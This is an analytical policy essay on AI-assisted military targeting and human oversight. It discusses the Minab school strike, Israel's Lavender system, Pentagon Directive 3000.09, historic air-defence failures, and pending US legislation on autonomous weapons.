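The school building had belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that the school later had its own entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the target database, still listed the building as a military site. Officers at Central Command used this outdated information to create the coordinates for the strike.

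In 2019 an analyst recorded that the site seemed to have become a school, but in a tool that was not connected to the target database, according to press reports cited in a July letter from 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026). Others reviewed the site several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. Kaine (2026), one of the senators, asked the Pentagon in a separate letter what formal procedure analysts have for raising such concerns.

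The database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former DIA analyst who said in a documentary that the agency's rules required it to recheck developed targets every three to five years. The analyst said the agency fell far behind and its leaders considered this acceptable.

The mistake could also have been caught later. Cohen reported in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN, July) that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that intelligence on possible Iranian targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war. The warnings were part of the platform staff use to develop targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence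 warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If these reports are right, people overrode a correct warning from their software, the reverse of automation bias.

The final report remains unpublished. An officer from outside Central Command submitted findings in April, but Central Command held on to them. As of early July, nobody had ordered the DIA's full intelligence review, which almost always follows a strike of this importance. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review, and attributed the delay to failures going back years. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon would withhold the findings until after the midterm elections on 3 November. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

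The Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians shrank from 40 staff to nine during 2025, and defence officials told The Intercept (2026) that it may not investigate the Minab strike. The public account of the strike's causes therefore depends largely on anonymous officials, some of whom may be protecting their own agencies.

### Human error or too little time

Investigators considered whether AI models or other data software had caused the strike, but officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. Similar errors happened before Maven existed. In 1999 the CIA gave the military a target based on outdated maps, and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners had assumed that the CIA had verified the site.

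Albergotti argues that AI would probably have avoided the mistake at Minab, because software can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel and a simple web search would have found the school. The base was also a fixed target, which human analysts select long in advance, while the military mostly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

The legal scholars Woodcock and Dorsey accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence, but argue that it turned that intelligence into strikes at a speed and scale that left fewer opportunities to verify it. In their view, the delays that such software removes are also when people doubt, check and consider the law. Three people familiar with American vetting told the Washington Post that, given the pace of the operation, older targets may not have been rechecked. O'Connor adds that some media reports blamed the strike partly on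 over-reliance on AI.

American doctrine includes a separate, optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. According to the Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report, a former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this check on the first day of a campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command carried out the check.

The evidence so far points to an old human error that people missed because they were in a hurry. Studying the same database entry for longer would not have exposed it, because the analyst's note was in another system, but the warning about old data was a reason to look elsewhere. Commanders had time to act on that warning, since the administration had spent weeks planning the war and no incoming missile forced the decision. Minab is therefore weak evidence that machine speed makes human judgment impossible,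 but better evidence that commanders who can strike 1,000 targets in a day will want a list of 1,000, even if their staff can't vouch for all of it.

Maven let a small staff plan more strikes, but it did not add people to keep the records accurate. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Project Maven at its start, said that in 2017 he could already barely find people for targeting jobs. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

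A slower campaign might still have hit the school. Iran's navy was a top priority for the Trump administration, so the base could have been on a first-day list of only 100 targets, with the same faulty entry. The unpublished findings might show how many other targets carried the warning and how many of those targets were rechecked by commanders. If commanders waived the warning for hundreds of sites to fill the opening day's list, the case for blaming the tempo would be much stronger.

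In either case, attackers have the same legal duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) therefore rejects the idea that the strike was a "blameless mistake". Cooper's assurance is about who decides, but the law also covers what that person did to verify the target. At Minab, a human may well have made the final decision, as Cooper promised, using information that was at least ten years out of date.

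### Lavender and the 20-second approval

The most direct allegation that human approval became a formality concerns Israel. In April 2024 +972 Magazine, a news site run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, published an investigation based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They said an AI system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. After a check of several hundred names found the system about 90% accurate, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target. According to the investigation, officers used that time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

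The 20-second figure is an officer's own estimate of the time spent on a decision, unlike the 86 seconds in Iran. A lack of staff hardly explains such short reviews. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 people takes 206 hours, or about a week's work for five officers. At ten minutes each, it would have taken about 150 officers the same week, which is a large but not impossible number for an army at war. According to the officers, commanders had decided that the machine was accurate enough. But if the 90% figure held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the people on it were there by mistake.

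The failure also differed from the one at Minab, where human analysts had put the site on the list and commanders dismissed an automatic warning. In the +972 account, software put people on the list and officers hardly checked it, which is much closer to the fear that humans will keep approving targets after they have stopped judging them.

The Israeli military denied the account. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Officers in a hurry could have spent only 20 seconds on each examination despite that rule, so the denial does not establish what happened in practice. Records of how long the examinations took and how many targets the analysts rejected would provide much of the missing evidence.

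## Directive 3000.09 and the human role in lethal force

The Pentagon's main policy on human control of weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Its current text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets conditions for building and using autonomous weapons. It does not ban them, contrary to a number of news reports, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) points out. It also does not guarantee that a person approves every strike, though officials sometimes describe it that way. In June 2026 a defence official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

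### Three kinds of weapon

The directive sorts weapons by what the operator does, regardless of how advanced the technology is. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Some are "operator-supervised", meaning they are designed so that a person can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

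| Category in the directive | What the operator does | Nearest loop term | Extra review by senior officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | Selects the target or target group | In the loop | No |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches and can stop an engagement | On the loop | Yes, except for certain local defences |
| Other autonomous | Activates the weapon | Out of the loop | Yes, except for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment |

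The directive's terms match the loop terms only loosely. A single selection can cover a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, so one human decision may lead to many engagements. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a certain model, is too broad to count as a specific target group.

Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* tests this boundary with an example. A brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search the area for tanks that seem to belong to the original group, a person has chosen the group but software is deciding which tanks are in it. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm would still count as semi-autonomous.

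A weapon's category can also depend on a setting. Anduril's Altius drone can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator has to approve each attack. The directive partly addresses this by requiring the senior review for any weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and by barring commanders from using a weapon outside the terms of its approval.

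### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The directive requires all these weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls it a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. Human judgment can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, without manual control. A commander may make those decisions hours before the weapon finds a target.

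Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get more input from its operator. Testers must try it against an enemy who adapts, and operators must have an interface they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions off. But the directive sets no minimum time for a decision, so a supervisor could be exercising an appropriate level of judgment with either four seconds or four minutes to decide.

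Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, but a recent law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

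One exemption covers supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, provided they select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. The Pentagon has in effect accepted that a person can't approve every shot during such attacks.

### What a supervisor can miss

Long before modern AI, the US military accepted weapons that could fire without a person approving each shot. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American warships have carried since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself. Aegis, the system that connects a warship's radar to its missiles, has an automatic mode for heavy attacks. The crew chooses when to turn these functions on and can stop them.

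If a ship's radar first detects a sea-skimming missile 25 kilometres away, and the missile travels at 300 metres a second, it will arrive in 83 seconds. When it is two kilometres away, fewer than seven seconds remain. The attacker's missile sets this limit, so a commander can't get more time by hiring more analysts. This is the strongest example for the hyperwar argument, but it is unusually simple, because very little at sea looks like a missile flying straight at a ship.

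The same arrangement failed in busier skies during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The software classified the descending Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar, and the jet's identification signal did not correct the error. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and chose to fire.

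A British board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the crew's training had focused on recognising general threats and neglected false alarms. It also found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. The minute was long enough to prevent the deaths, but the crew had little cause to doubt the label on the screen and good reason to fear that waiting would kill them.

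A different failure of supervision led to the shootdown of the F/A-18. Paul Scharre, who helped write the 2012 directive, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that an officer facing an apparent ballistic missile ordered the launchers made ready but did not order them to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. The officer was formally on the loop but had lost track of what the system would do next.

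The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that the Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks. Iraq launched few missiles, while the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so even if the system rarely misidentified aircraft, it was likely to hit a friendly one eventually. Whether an automatic system is safe enough therefore depends partly on the conditions in which it is used.

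Leaving the decision to people does not guarantee the right one either. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an Aegis cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people aboard. The crew had minutes to decide, and some members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's system had recorded it climbing.

### Software that recommends targets

Directive 3000.09 applies only to weapons, so it does not cover software such as Maven, which only recommends targets. If an officer then orders a missile strike on a recommended target, the missile is semi-autonomous because a person selected its target, and it needs no senior review. The time the officer spends on the decision makes no difference, so a 20-second approval like those that Israeli officers described to +972 Magazine would count as an operator's selection.

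Oddly, the directive requires two rounds of senior review for a drone that picks its own targets over an empty stretch of sea while a supervisor watches for an hour, but none for a program that fills a commander's list with a thousand targets in a city. The requirement for appropriate human judgment also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but it concerns how the weapon is designed and how its operators are trained, so a missile can meet it even when the staff have more targets than they can check.

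Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want to change the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon system to cover any "agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or is software commanding one. They argue that the directive already defines autonomy by function, and that software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones will soon perform that function without an operator. Under their definition, such software would face the same tests as a drone that chooses its own targets.

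Bondar and Mande's definition keeps the words about human intervention, so a program that needs an officer's approval for each strike would arguably remain outside it. They also write that the directive would cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That broader version could include Maven, but it might also require three busy Pentagon officials to review a great deal of ordinary military software.

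Just Security proposes a smaller change. The Pentagon would keep its definitions, explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be, and state where "agentic" AI (software that plans and carries out several steps by itself) belongs. This would help with the scattered tanks. But neither proposal clearly deals with an officer who has 20 seconds to review a recommendation. A rule for that case would have to govern the review itself, for example by requiring commanders to keep records of it.

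### How much an approval is worth

Researchers can test whether people check a machine's advice. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the directive's 2023 update at the Pentagon, and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments, published in 2024 as *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers.

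People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the machine's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among people who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected whether people switched their answers. If soldiers behave the same way, a short introductory course could worsen automation bias by teaching them enough to trust the software but too little to recognise its mistakes.

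It is far from certain that the result applies to military officers. The participants were members of the public, nobody's life depended on their answers, and trained officers may be either more careful or more used to accepting what the screen shows. The experiment is good evidence that people can approve a decision without exercising independent judgment, but it doesn't show how often this happens in a targeting cell.

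Witnesses made this argument to Congress on 16 September 2026, at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports their warning that human approval may not ensure control, because AI increasingly identifies and recommends targets and leaves people less time to intervene. Their concern extended beyond weapons that pick their own targets, and so beyond the directive. The five witnesses came from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. None represented the Pentagon or a manufacturer, either of which might have answered that much of the checking happens before approval.

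### The revision and the bills in Congress

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. As of early December the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text, so it is unclear whether the update is finished or what it changes. By law the Pentagon must explain any change to the defence committees of Congress within 30 days, but that notice does not have to be public.

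Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology can be out of date in six months, which is a reason to review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, feared that the Pentagon would move too fast and that taking people out of the kill chain would make it easier to go to war.

A January memo on adopting AI "apparently removed" the requirement for appropriate human judgment, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But the Congressional Research Service still listed the requirement as policy in late March, and the official who spoke to NOTUS in June treated the directive as still in force. The memo may show that the Pentagon's leaders want to move away from the requirement, but it is poor evidence that they had abolished it.

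The directive is only a policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation tells the armed services committees that federal law does not clearly prevent AI weapons from killing people without real human control.

The Senate's committee proposed to change this in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and require that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". People would have to be able to supervise the systems, stop them and take manual control. The systems would also have to record the data and logic behind each choice of target,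 and the Pentagon would log failures and near misses. The draft would bar AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

The draft also covers some of the software that the directive misses, since it would forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without appropriate human judgment. It doesn't say how much judgment is appropriate, and "responsibility" is a weaker word than "control", because a commander can be responsible for a strike that nobody had time to examine. The records may prove more useful than the principle, since investigators could use them to learn what a reviewer saw. Enforcement is also a worry because the bill relies on the Pentagon's testing office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

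The committee was open to these weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. In mid-November, *Defense, 2027*, a summary from the Republican side of the Senate Appropriations Committee, still referred to the defence bill by its Senate number, which suggests that it had not yet become law.

A bipartisan House bill from July goes further in one respect. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that does not use AI, at least for an initial period. This is the most direct answer so far to automation bias, because the second check doesn't depend on the same software. The check would not have helped at Minab if, as officials say, human analysts put the school on the list. The bill's main clause is looser, calling for "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop",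 and the "or" seems to allow a supervisor who never approves a shot.

### Anthropic and "any lawful use"

In a February 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic tried to set a firmer limit by contract, one that ruled out fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to designate the company a "supply chain risk". Human Rights Watch reports that the Pentagon quickly signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use" of its products.

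Because American policy doesn't ban any autonomous weapon, "any lawful use" can include one that has passed the senior review or had it waived by the deputy secretary. Anthropic was therefore asking for more than the directive requires. The Pentagon reasonably objects that elected governments should decide how to fight, and that a supplier should not be able to change the rules in the middle of a war. Bondar and Mande similarly argue that the military should own its main command software so that a chief executive's decision can't affect it. But the objection is weaker here because the public rules don't define their central term.

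The line would also not have applied to much of the war in Iran. Claude was reportedly used there to help people find and assess possible targets, and a system used that way is not an autonomous weapon under the directive.

### Faster fielding and firmer limits

In early October Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy" against a fast-moving threat (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*).

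There are serious arguments for adopting autonomous systems quickly. When Iran shot down an American F-15E in April 2026, rescuing its two crew members took 155 aircraft, according to CSIS. An uncrewed aircraft would have needed no rescue. A 2018 US government paper argued that automated targeting could hit military objectives more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Bondar and Mande add that waiting is a disadvantage, because Russia is learning from every autonomous system it uses in Ukraine. They want the United States to begin in exercises, where mistakes do less harm.

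The rescue supports taking people out of the cockpit, but remote piloting also does that. The claim about Russia is less certain than it sounds, because the same CSIS paper says both that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems and that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy. Still, the call for early experiments is reasonable, and people who want firmer limits should welcome the evidence.

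ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) accepts that the case for autonomy is serious, but objects to extending it from air defence, where conditions are narrow, to ground operations and cities. Developers train modern AI systems instead of programming each response, and nobody can reliably predict how these systems will behave in conditions unlike their training. The Patriot air-defence system had a far easier task than telling a combatant from a civilian in a street, and it still mistook friendly jets for missiles.

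About 30 countries want a preemptive ban on autonomous weapons, but the United States does not support one, and the United Nations forum that has discussed these weapons since 2014 works by consensus. Horowitz takes a position between these positions. He told NOTUS that he was not very worried about the directive's revision, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to write the human role in decisions about force into law. His trust is well founded for a weapon that might attack its own side, as the Patriot did, because soldiers will refuse to stand near it. The military has less to lose from a weapon whose errors harm foreign civilians, so a law would matter more there.
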